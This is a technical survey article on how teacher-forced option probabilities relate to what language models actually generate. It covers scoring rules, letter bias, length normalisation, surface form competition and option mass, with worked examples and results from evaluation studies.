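# Teacher-forced option probabilities as a measure of what language models choose in free generation

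## The two measurements and how they are related

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers can measure which of several answers a model favours in two ways. In free generation, the model writes its own reply and the researcher extracts an answer from it. In teacher-forced scoring, the researcher feeds the model each candidate answer and reads off the probability the model gives it. Teacher-forced scoring takes little compute and yields a graded number, and many published findings about what models prefer rely on it. However, people who use a model see only what it writes. An exact identity connects the two measurements and limits how they can disagree.

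### Tokens, templates and decoding

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one. To write a reply, the software uses this distribution to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the turn.

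A decoding rule determines how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt has a single reply. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so replies vary from run to run. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding. Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature 1 with no truncation, which draws from the model's full distribution.

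A chat model's template wraps the user's message in markers that separate the speakers and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token is the first token of the reply. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scored position" for the place where a scorer reads the next-token distribution. This is often the start of the reply, but a researcher can move it by supplying the reply's first words.

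Vision-language models take an image along with the text, but they differ in how they bring the image in. Among the eleven open models in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), Emu3-Chat turns the image into tokens of the text vocabulary, while Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps it out of the token stream and connects it to the language layers through cross-attention. They all answer questions by producing a next-token distribution, so the scoring calculation is the same as for a text-only model.

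Much of the evidence on forced scores comes from testing these models on conflict items, which are questions for which two sources support different answers. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses 2,765 such items, built from document scans, photographs and real-world scenes, each with a passage that contradicts the image. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) pairs a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another, and charts with reports that contradict them. Neither answer counts as correct. The aim is to learn which source the model follows, so the method used to read off its answer matters a good deal.

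### Teacher forcing and the forced score

"Teacher forcing" originally referred to a training method. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network learns to predict each item of a training sequence from the true items before it, even where its own predictions would have been different. In free-running mode, each item the network samples becomes input for the next step, so small errors can compound. Lamb and colleagues plotted the internal states of a recurrent network in both modes and found that by step 500 they occupied clearly distinct regions. Errors have little chance to compound in an answer of one or two tokens, but much more if the model writes a long explanation first.

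Evaluation borrows the device and puts a candidate answer where the training text used to be. Ghosh and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. They build the context c, append the candidate a, and run the joined text through the model. The logits at position p−1 give the probability of the token at position p. The researcher takes the logarithms of these probabilities for the candidate's own tokens, ignores the prompt's, and adds them up:

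log p(a | c) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | c, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and the sum is the forced score. Standard software works the same way. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, uses the LM Evaluation Harness, which computes this quantity for every option and selects the highest. (The dataset's reported results divide by length first.)

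Each term in the sum takes the candidate's earlier tokens as given, whether or not the model would have written them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that after "Massachusetts" a model may find "Institute of Technology" likely whatever the question. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions where its own reply disagreed with the reference answer. Under teacher forcing, 37.6% of the reference tokens still ranked first at their positions, but every token ranked first on 0.0% of the items. A good score on individual tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model would produce the whole answer.

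With two candidates, the natural summary is the preference margin, the forced score of one minus that of the other. For a conflict item with a text answer a_T and an image answer a_V:

m = log p(a_T | c) − log p(a_V | c)

A positive margin favours the text answer, a negative margin favours the image answer, and the margin's size shows how strongly. Barua and colleagues convert the margin into a two-answer probability with 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which maps a margin of zero to 0.5. They and Ghosh and colleagues average each score over the candidate's tokens before subtracting, whereas *Believing Is Seeing* uses the sum. When a candidate has several tokens, only the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

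### What the summed score equals

Suppose a model samples its reply from context c at temperature 1, without truncation. The probability that the reply starts with the candidate's first token, a₁, is p(a₁ | c). If it does, the probability that the candidate's second token, a₂, comes next is p(a₂ | c, a₁), and so on. The product of these terms is the probability that the reply begins with the whole candidate, and the logarithm of that product is the forced score. Forced scoring therefore directly computes the probability that sampling estimates. If the forced score is log 0.12, for example, about 1,200 of 10,000 sampled replies will begin with the candidate.

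The score for "gray" is the probability that the reply begins with "gray", so it also covers "gray with some blue". To get the probability that the reply is only "gray", the researcher has to include the token that ends the turn. The identity also concerns one particular sequence of tokens, and a string can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Finally, the identity assumes that scoring and generation use the same computation, so a forced score from one installation does not exactly describe what another will write. When Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, ran Qwen2.5 7B as a 4-bit file under a different inference library and left the rating configurations unchanged, a median 21% of the screening decisions changed.

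With the computation held fixed and an extraction step that reads replies correctly, a forced comparison and a generated answer can differ for only four reasons:

- The strings scored may not be the strings the model uses. It may write "grey" or "overcast" where the researcher scored "gray". Dividing by length also alters how the candidates compare.
- The scored position may be a place where the model would write something else, so that the candidates hold only a sliver of the probability there (a low option mass).
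- The model may write other text before its answer, and the answer then depends on that text.
- The decision rule may differ. A forced comparison picks the candidate with the higher score. A generated reply comes from greedy decoding or from a random draw.

For the effect of earlier text there is a formula. If r stands for whatever the model writes before it answers, then

P(answer a) = Σᵣ p(r | c) · p(a | c, r)

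Free generation averages over all openings r, weighted by how often the model writes each one, while a forced score at the start of the reply covers only the empty opening. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) likewise describes immediate scoring and free reasoning as queries about "two different conditional events". This mismatch can occur within a single experiment. For arithmetic items, Ghosh and colleagues ask the model to solve the problem step by step and then give its answer after a delimiter. For the forced score, they insert the delimiter immediately, without the steps, and state that the margin therefore measures a direct-answer preference.

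### An invented example

One item in Barua and colleagues' dataset asks what colour the sky is. The image shows a blue sky, but the passage describes it as overcast and gray. The probabilities below are invented, as is the assumption that the prompt doesn't specify the form of the reply.

| Reply | Probability | Source followed |
|---|---|---|
| "gray" | 0.12 | text |
| "blue" | 0.08 | image |
| a sentence ending in "gray" | 0.30 | text |
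| a sentence ending in "blue" | 0.50 | image |

A researcher scores "gray" (the text answer) and "blue" (the image answer) at the first token of the reply and finds probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08. The margin is log(0.12/0.08) = 0.405, and the two-answer probability of the text answer is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60, so by this measure the text answer is more likely. A second researcher samples many replies and reads the answers. The text answer appears in 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42 of them, so by this measure the image answer is more likely.

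Both researchers' arithmetic is correct. The 0.60 is the text answer's share among one-word replies, which are a fifth of the total. Its share among full sentences is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Weighting the two shares by how often each kind of reply occurs gives 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.42, the generated rate.

If all the sentences begin "The sky is", the researcher can place those words at the start of the reply and score the candidates after them. The text answer then gets a probability of 0.375 and the margin becomes −0.511, so the margin's sign now matches the majority of sampled replies. The probability is still slightly off because this measurement excludes the one-word replies.

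The table does not determine what greedy decoding would produce. If all the sentences open with "The", that token has probability 0.80, so greedy decoding picks it and the reply always ends in "blue". If the 0.80 is instead spread evenly over a dozen openings, each has a probability below 0.12, and "gray" becomes the most probable first token. Greedy decoding then always writes "gray", even though 58% of sampled replies still end in "blue".

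### Greedy and sampled decisions

The decision rule alone can make the two measurements disagree. Suppose a model always answers in one token, with probability 0.60 on "gray" and 0.40 on "blue", so the margin is positive. Greedy decoding gives "gray" on every run, which agrees with the sign of the margin. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "gray" on 60% of runs, so a single sampled reply has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the sign. This is expected from a probability of 0.60 and is not a failure of the forced score. At temperature 0.5, the odds of "gray" rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and its share of runs rises to 69%.

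When an answer has more than one spelling, greedy decoding can choose a different answer from the one with the highest total probability. Suppose the model gives 0.28 to "gray", 0.24 to "grey" and 0.38 to "blue". A scorer that adds the two spellings together gets 0.52 for gray, and sampled replies will also favor gray, but greedy decoding outputs "blue" because it is the most probable single string. When candidates have several tokens, greedy decoding can also miss the more probable string, because it picks the first token without taking the later ones into account.

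The fair decoding rule for the comparison depends on how people run the model. Ghosh and colleagues decode their open models greedily, which suits a comparison with the sign of the margin. People usually use sampling with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that these models need a temperature above zero to get their best scores, and that the documentation for the Qwen models includes a warning against greedy decoding.

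### Why researchers use forced scores

One reason to use teacher-forced probabilities is that they take less computation than free generation. Scoring a short candidate takes a single pass through the network, with no token-by-token writing or repeated sampling. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations about images, reports that reading the probabilities was faster than generating and parsing text, and that the time saved allowed the use of a larger model.

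Forced scores also remove the need to interpret free text, because the set of candidate answers is fixed. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls interpreting free text the "Key Problem" of evaluation, because there are many ways to word the same answer and the best automatic tools for recognising them are the models under test.

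The graded value may matter most in research on conflicts. A model that already follows the text on a clean item will keep giving the text answer as the image gets blurrier, so its generated choices don't change. Ghosh and colleagues adopted the margin partly because it still changes in such cases. Qian and colleagues see the same advantage early in training, when a model's probability for the correct option can rise steadily for a long time before that option overtakes the others and accuracy improves.

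The margin is also useful for studying a model's internals because it is a smooth function of the network's activations. A researcher can compute its gradient to see which activations would raise or lower it, which isn't possible with a generated word because that is a discrete choice. *Believing Is Seeing* uses the margin at intermediate layers and under interventions on the network, and counts a decision as reversed when the margin's sign flips.

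The main practical obstacle to measuring option probabilities is lack of access to them. Biderman and colleagues observe that many commercial interfaces do not expose the log-probabilities that standard benchmarks need, so evaluators must use generated text instead. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues could report only generated answers for GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

### From base models to chat models

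Evaluators began scoring options when they had little alternative. A base model, trained only to continue text, often does not answer a question in a usable form. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Look at the Text* that evaluators ranked options by log-probability because models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and their completions were hard to interpret. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable responses, produced chat models that could state a choice in plain words. Wang and colleagues argue that this made the probability method less appropriate, since the first token may not match the answer that the text goes on to give.

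Evaluation practice has since split by type of model. Lambert describes option scoring as standard for models in pretraining, and generation followed by answer extraction as standard for post-trained models since about 2024. OpenAI's evaluation library, *simple evals*, likewise has the model reason before it answers, and its documentation describes some older prompting styles as carryovers from base models. Research on conflict items does not follow this split. Barua and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues and *Believing Is Seeing* all take forced scores from instruction-tuned models to get a graded margin. The first two also checked their margins against generated answers. Barua and colleagues call their margin an acceptable proxy but say it does not directly measure how often a model gives each answer in open-ended generation. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the margin and the generated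 choice are not interchangeable.

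## Which answer strings are scored and how their scores are compared

A forced score applies to one exact string, so before scoring, a researcher has to choose which strings will represent the answers and how to compare their scores. Either choice can change which answer ranks first, even when the model and question stay the same.

### Letter or answer text

Qian and colleagues compare three formats for questions with fixed options. The cloze format includes only the question in the prompt and scores the full text of each answer. The multiple-choice format also lists the answers beside letters in the prompt, and scores the letters. A hybrid format lists the answers without letters and scores their full texts.

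A letter is usually a single token, so its summed and averaged scores are identical, and the prompt fixes the answer's wording. But the model has to match letters to contents, which small models do poorly. Qian and colleagues compared the formats by whether scores during pretraining rose with training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. For models with 2 billion parameters, the cloze format won 76% of its paired comparisons and the letter format 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. They tested benchmarks for base models, so their results don't show which format best predicts a chat model's replies.

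Training can improve label scores without improving full-text scores. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned very small models to output the correct label, and the same trained models were consistently less accurate at ranking the full answer texts by log-probability. If the goal is to predict what users will see, the scoring format should match the prompt they send. When users ask an open question, a letter score measures the model's reply to a different prompt.

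### Letter habits and counterbalancing

Models can favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. Guo and colleagues cite an early case from Robinson and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" under both orderings of the same list. Researchers usually correct for this by counterbalancing, where they show each option under both letters and average the results.

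Averaging over both orderings can hide a model's bias toward one label. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values, and collected 40 one-letter replies per dilemma, half under each ordering. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" on all 20 runs under each ordering. Its chosen value therefore changed with the ordering, and its average rate of choosing either value was exactly 0.50, as it would be for a model with no preference between the values.

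Won and colleagues also computed an index of how far the averages lie from 0.5, which is 0 for even splits and 1 for unanimous choices. When they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash through a client that allowed little reasoning, its index was 0.06 and all 18 dilemmas were "locked", meaning that it gave the same letter under both orderings. With reasoning enabled, its index was 0.63 and the locked share fell to 0.22. They recommend reporting that share beside any averaged result. An indifferent model would look locked on about a third of the dilemmas by chance, so Claude Sonnet 5's 9 out of 18 is only weak evidence of locking.

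Those were generated letters, and averaging forced scores works differently. Suppose the model favors the letter B by 3 in log-odds and the content of one option by 1. That option's margin is 1 − 3 = −2 when it is labeled A and 1 + 3 = 4 when it is labeled B. The average is 1, which correctly recovers the content preference. But under greedy decoding the model writes "B" both times, so the content preference never decides a reply. Reporting the two margins separately would show this.

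### The space before the letter

Many prompts end in "Answer:", and tokenisers often have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front. Some researchers put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter, while others score the space and letter as one token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models both ways on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. Scoring the space with the letter raised every model's accuracy, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 81.93% to 83.24% and took the lead from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which rose from 82.31% to 82.60%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the continuation of a passage, the same Qwen model gained more than 11 points. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, its gain on MMLU shrank from 2.46 points to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

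Numbered options raise a different problem because the Llama 3.1 tokeniser splits a space and a digit into two tokens. If every option starts with a space, a scorer that uses only the first token gives them all the same score. Guo and colleagues advise checking that the options' first tokens differ after the actual prompt, because encoding the options in isolation can mislead. Scoring whole strings can be less sensitive to the space. On 240 reading passages and three Qwen3 models, they found that scoring strings with and without the space selected the same option in 96% to 98% of cases. The choice without the space also matched the model's greedy answer whenever they could extract one.

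### One string or all its paraphrases

When the candidates are answer texts, the same answer can be worded in many ways. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so probability given to one wording is unavailable to the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from this problem and illustrates it with a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub". If the only correct option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", that string scores low even though "Bathtub" is also a good answer, and a wrong option such as "Puddle" can score higher. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" more probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" more than "U.S. of A."

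One remedy is to score several wordings of each option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase every option and gave each option the score of its best wording. On ARC, a set of school science questions, replacing only the correct answer with its best paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14 for models with 3 and 8 billion. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

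Janeiro and colleagues score each answer by its best wording because they want to know whether the model knows the fact in any form. To predict replies, it may be better to sum the probabilities of all its wordings. In the earlier example with two spellings of gray, the best-wording rule gives blue, which matches greedy decoding, while the sum gives gray, which matches most sampled replies. Log-probabilities can't be summed this way, and the sum must not include both a string and a longer string that begins with it, because that would count some replies twice.

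*Apples to Apples?* (2026) disputes the assumption that paraphrases should receive similar probabilities. Two wordings rarely carry exactly the same information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect equal scores. This is a fair objection to treating every difference between paraphrases' scores as an error. Their probabilities can still be summed, because the sum only requires that the extraction step map both strings to the same answer.

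Scoring a form of the answer that the model wouldn't generate can also make a change in preference look more consequential than it is. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models on scores from a judge model that favoured one animal, and tracked the preference margin between two animal names. In one experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a judge favouring sloths and a judge favouring lemurs produced models whose likelihood ratios for the two names differed by about 18%. The measured change in sampled choices was 0.0015, which they count as zero. They argue that behaviour depends on whether the shift affects the form of the name that the model would generate.

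Some studies convert the scores to shares, dividing each candidate's probability by the total for the list. *JET* (2026) illustrates this with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, which become 0.75 and 0.25. Listing the second candidate twice would reduce the first one's share to 0.60 without any change in the model. Shares also leave out everything else the model might write. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of "camel" among eight answer strings rose from 37.8% to 40.0% for Qwen2.5, while the rate of "camel" in its greedy replies stayed at 1.8%.

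### Summed and averaged scores

An extra token can never raise a summed log-probability, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Longer candidates therefore tend to score lower, and many researchers divide the sum by length to compensate. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), for example, scores six possible replies by average log-probability per token and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's choice, without generating any text.

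Summing and averaging token log-probabilities can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose candidate T has one token with a log-probability of −1.5, and candidate V has three tokens at −2.0, −0.1 and −0.1. The sums are −1.5 and −2.2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.223 and 0.111, so sampled replies will begin with T about twice as often as with V. The averages are −1.5 and −0.73, so V scores higher under averaging. V's average corresponds to 0.48, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, not the probability that the model writes V.

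In general, if S is a candidate's summed score and n its number of tokens, the averaged margin is

m_avg = S_T/n_T − S_V/n_V

while the log-odds that a sampled reply begins with T rather than V are S_T − S_V. In the example, the log-odds are +0.70 and the averaged margin is −0.77. Converting them to two-answer probabilities gives T 0.67 from the sum and 0.32 from the average.

If both candidates have the same number of tokens, averaging doesn't change the sign of the margin, but the averaged margin can still differ from the log-odds. For example, if both have three tokens and the log-odds are 3, the averaged margin is 1, and converting it to a probability gives 0.73 instead of the correct 0.95. Barua and colleagues convert averaged scores, so their two-answer probabilities match the odds of generation only when both answers are single tokens.

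Averaging remains popular partly because it often improves accuracy. For the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2%, though it lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 67.0%. They suggest that models may assign too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which would penalize longer strings more. Token count may also be a rough estimate of how rare a string is. Some researchers divide by character count instead. *Punching Above Their Weight* found that this often worked better than dividing by token count on HellaSwag and on PIQA, another multiple-choice test, but not in every case. None of these results shows that a length correction brings the forced choice closer to the generated one, because a correction can raise accuracy by selecting correct answers that the model would not have written.

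The choice of scoring rule matters more for some claims than for others. When Ghosh and colleagues varied the strength of the length correction, their main contrast kept the same direction in every model. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared forced scores for candidate responses with results from questionnaires, averaged over eight models. For one 40-item questionnaire about values, the rank correlation was 0.31 with summed scores and −0.04 with averaged ones. The study's overall conclusion that the two methods agree poorly held under both rules, but anyone citing either correlation would need to state which rule produced it.

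### Correcting for how common a string is

Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy for surface form competition is to subtract the score a string gets without the question. They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

PMI_DC(a) = log p(a | question) − log p(a | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short text that sets up the kind of answer expected but omits the content of the question. For "The bar closed because", with the candidates "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", the domain premise is just "because". The score measures how much the question raises a string's probability compared with the domain premise alone, which adjusts for strings that are unlikely in any context.

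Across 16 test sets and eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this rule had the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% under the raw sum to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag.

To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Each option became part of the context, and the model scored the same fixed string after it, so no two wordings competed. One example supports the explanation well: "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as answers, but the fixed string scored about −12 after either one. The overall results support it less clearly, since reversal raised the raw rule's accuracy for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and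 lowered it for three, including the largest (85.2% to 83.6%). Holtzman and colleagues point out that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may partly explain these results.

Even where the correction improves accuracy, it moves the score away from the probability of generation, because a model's general tendency to favor common strings affects what it writes. The table compares five rules for the earlier candidates T and V, assuming that they score −1.0 and −4.0 without the question and that T is ten characters long and V is six.

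| Rule | T | V | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.50 | −2.20 | T |
| First token only | −1.50 | −2.00 | T |
| Average per token | −1.50 | −0.73 | V |
| Average per character | −0.15 | −0.37 | T |
| Sum minus score without the question | −0.50 | +1.80 | V |

The last rule selects V because the question makes V about six times as likely, even though T is still twice as likely as V to begin the reply. Qian and colleagues note that exponentiating this kind of score can give a value above 1, so the result isn't a probability.

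Janeiro and colleagues compared several scoring rules with generated answers. They trained one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so that both saw the same facts. When the models wrote their answers to the easier ARC questions, their accuracy was almost equal, at 33.1% and 33.2%. Every rule for forced scoring put the English model ahead, by 5.3 points with the raw sum, 5.9 per character, 8.0 per token and 4.4 with a correction for common strings. However, the written answers had to match a reference exactly, and such low accuracy may have hidden a real difference.

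### What the later tokens hide

In candidate V, the model writes the first token only 13.5% of the time, but the two later tokens are almost certain once teacher forcing has supplied the first. The sum includes the full penalty for the unlikely first token, while the average spreads it over three tokens. A count of correctly predicted tokens can miss it altogether.

Research on model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, often counts how many tokens of the reference answer the model ranks first. Liu and colleagues found that this count hardly separates facts a model has learned from facts it hasn't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked 40.6% of the reference tokens first when its own reply agreed with the reference answer, and 37.6% when it disagreed.

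Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested what happens when an edited model has to continue from its own tokens. They used Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions, kept the same prompts with task instructions, and counted the share of answer tokens that matched the target. The drop depended heavily on the editing method:

| Editing method | Teacher forcing | Generation |
|---|---|---|
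| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| GRACE | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The study's main reported gap is larger, with success of about 96% under earlier evaluations and 38.5% under its own. Teacher forcing explains only part of that gap, because changes to the prompt, the stopping rule and the grading also contributed to it.

The stopping rule also matters for forced scores, because they usually stop at the end of the candidate answer. When Yang and colleagues let the edited models write until they stopped naturally, ROME's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. One reply gave the target answer "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A candidate score that leaves out the end-of-turn token would measure only the probability of "April 1st".

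Speech synthesis offers a parallel. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Where More Than Which*, studied VoxCPM2, a text-to-speech system that accepts tags such as "[laugh]" to request sounds. They measured how much better the system predicted real recordings when given the correct tag instead of a substitute. Further training widened this teacher-forced gap from 0.15% to 0.29% of the loss, but none of the eleven training variants raised the rate at which the requested sound appeared by more than 5 points. They observe that predicting how a laugh continues once it is audible is a different task from starting one. The system produces short stretches of audio, not words, so this is only an analogy to multi-token answers.

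A researcher can score only the first token of each answer. The main margin in *Believing Is Seeing* is the logit of the image answer's first token minus the logit of the other answer's first token. Both logits come from the same position, so the softmax denominator cancels and the difference equals the log-odds of the two tokens. The margin doesn't measure whether the model would finish either answer, and it is zero whenever both answers begin with the same token.

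### Comparisons of whole methods

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an early side-by-side comparison. It used items on seven aspects of language use, including irony, humour and metaphor, with 20 to 40 items for each aspect and two to five options per item. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL, all long since superseded.

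The researchers compared five methods. In free generation, each model wrote up to 50 tokens, with five random seeds at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, and the researchers classified the replies by hand. String scoring used the full answer texts, with and without corrections for length and prior probability. Label scoring used the options' letters or numbers. For the fourth method, the researchers asked the model to rate each option on a five-point scale. For the fifth, they compared numerical representations of the prompt and the option.

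Label scoring gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was the most accurate, and even string scoring was more accurate than label scoring. With text-davinci-002, the most accurate method depended on the aspect of language being tested. These accuracy comparisons don't measure how often forced and generated answers agree, because two methods can be equally accurate while choosing different options on many items.

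In 2026, Qian and colleagues found that changing the evaluation setup can overturn a model ranking. They evaluated six Norwegian models, identical except for their training data, under two setups that differed in format, length correction and the method of computing and combining scores. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6, and the training corpus that came first under one setup came last under the other.

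## Where in the reply the score is read

The same candidate strings can get different scores depending on where in the reply the researcher reads them. The software returns a score even where the model is about to write none of the candidates, and a researcher who sees only the preference margin can't tell when this happens.

### Option mass

Guo and colleagues measure how much of the next-token distribution falls on the candidates at all. Let c be the context up to the scored position, and let t₁(a | c) be the first token of candidate a when the tokeniser encodes it as a continuation of c. The option mass is

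μ(c) = Σ p(t | c), summed over the distinct tokens t₁(a | c)

Each token counts once, even if several candidates begin with it. If no candidate's token sequence begins with another's, the option mass is an upper limit on the probability that the reply begins with one of the candidates in full. When the option mass is 0.01, at least 99% of replies sampled at temperature 1 begin with something other than a complete candidate.

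An older result gives a reason for the median of 0.5 that Guo and colleagues use as their warning line. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, added up the probabilities of whole answer strings and worked out when the missing probability could change the answers' order. Suppose the top answer has 0.55 and the second has 0.35. Even if the other 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of the second answer, that answer would only reach 0.45. In general, the order is safe if the missing probability is smaller than the lead. The lead can't exceed the candidates' total, so this condition is never met when the total is below 0.5.

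### Why the margin does not show it

For single-token candidates the softmax denominator cancels, as it does in the first-token margin of *Believing Is Seeing*. *JET* writes that denominator as a separate normalising term, subtracted from the token's logit z_t:

log p(t | c) = z_t − log Σᵥ exp(z_v)

The other tokens in the vocabulary enter the calculation only through the normalising term, so once that term cancels, the margin carries no information about them.

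| | "gray" | "blue" | All other tokens | Margin | Share of "gray" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Model 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Model 1 begins 60% of its sampled replies with "gray", while Model 2 does so about once in 1.7 billion. Renormalising the two probabilities into shares doesn't separate the models either, because this makes the same comparison on a different scale.

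When candidates have several tokens, the normalising terms at their later positions don't cancel. But if the model is equally unlikely to start either answer, both summed scores fall by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't reflect that low probability.

Averaging over tokens creates a separate problem. Suppose one candidate has one token and the other has three, and a change of prompt makes both first tokens a billion times less likely. Each candidate's summed log-probability falls by 20.7. The short candidate's average also falls by 20.7, but the long one's falls by only 6.9, so the averaged margin moves 13.8 towards the long candidate even though the odds between the two haven't changed. Barua and colleagues average their scores, as do Ghosh and colleagues, so a low option mass could shift their margins towards the longer answer on any item whose answers differ in length.

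Researchers handle the missing probability in different ways. Lin reports the options' total probability before renormalising, to measure how fully the model kept to the requested format. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the five tokens returned by the interface. If the total is less than 0.90, it excludes the condition from any analysis that needs the full distribution.

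*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) puts survey questions to models, looks for option letters among the 20 most probable tokens, and renormalises over the options. If it finds no usable letter, it gives every option the same probability. A model that strongly favours one option but usually opens with a full sentence could therefore appear to have no preference.

### A model that answers the wrong question first

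Guo and colleagues found the problem in a forecasting task. A model writes a note of at most 32 words about a reading passage, then uses only the note to answer a multiple-choice question about the passage. Next, it sees the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 readers given only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecasting prompt quotes the full question, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast follows, and the scorer reads the probabilities of the five numbers at the first token of the reply.

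Qwen3-4B answers the quoted question before giving its forecast. On one item, it gives "A" a probability of about 1.0 and the five numbers a combined probability of 5.36 × 10⁻¹². When the model writes freely on that item, it produces "A" and then gives its forecast, "50", one line below where the score is read.

On 120 prompts of this kind, an answer letter was Qwen3-4B's most probable first token 118 times, and the median option mass was 1.42 × 10⁻¹⁵. A letter was still the most probable first token on 58 of the 60 prompts whose note was about an unrelated passage, so the model wasn't just copying an answer from the note.

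To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted only the quoted question's closing line from the prompt. In a separate test, they kept the line and began the reply with an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about". The table gives the results for seven models on the same 64 items.

| Model | Letter ranked first | Letter ranked first, line deleted | Median option mass | Median option mass after the stem |
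|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 0% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% | 0% | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9995 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 0% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.99999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.933 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 71.9% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 0.888 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 1.6% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 0% | at most 1.6% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.532 |

For the Qwen3 models, the deleted line was clearly responsible. Removing only the lettered choices still left a letter in first place on 67% to 89% of their items. Phi-3's rate reached zero only when both the line and the choices were removed.

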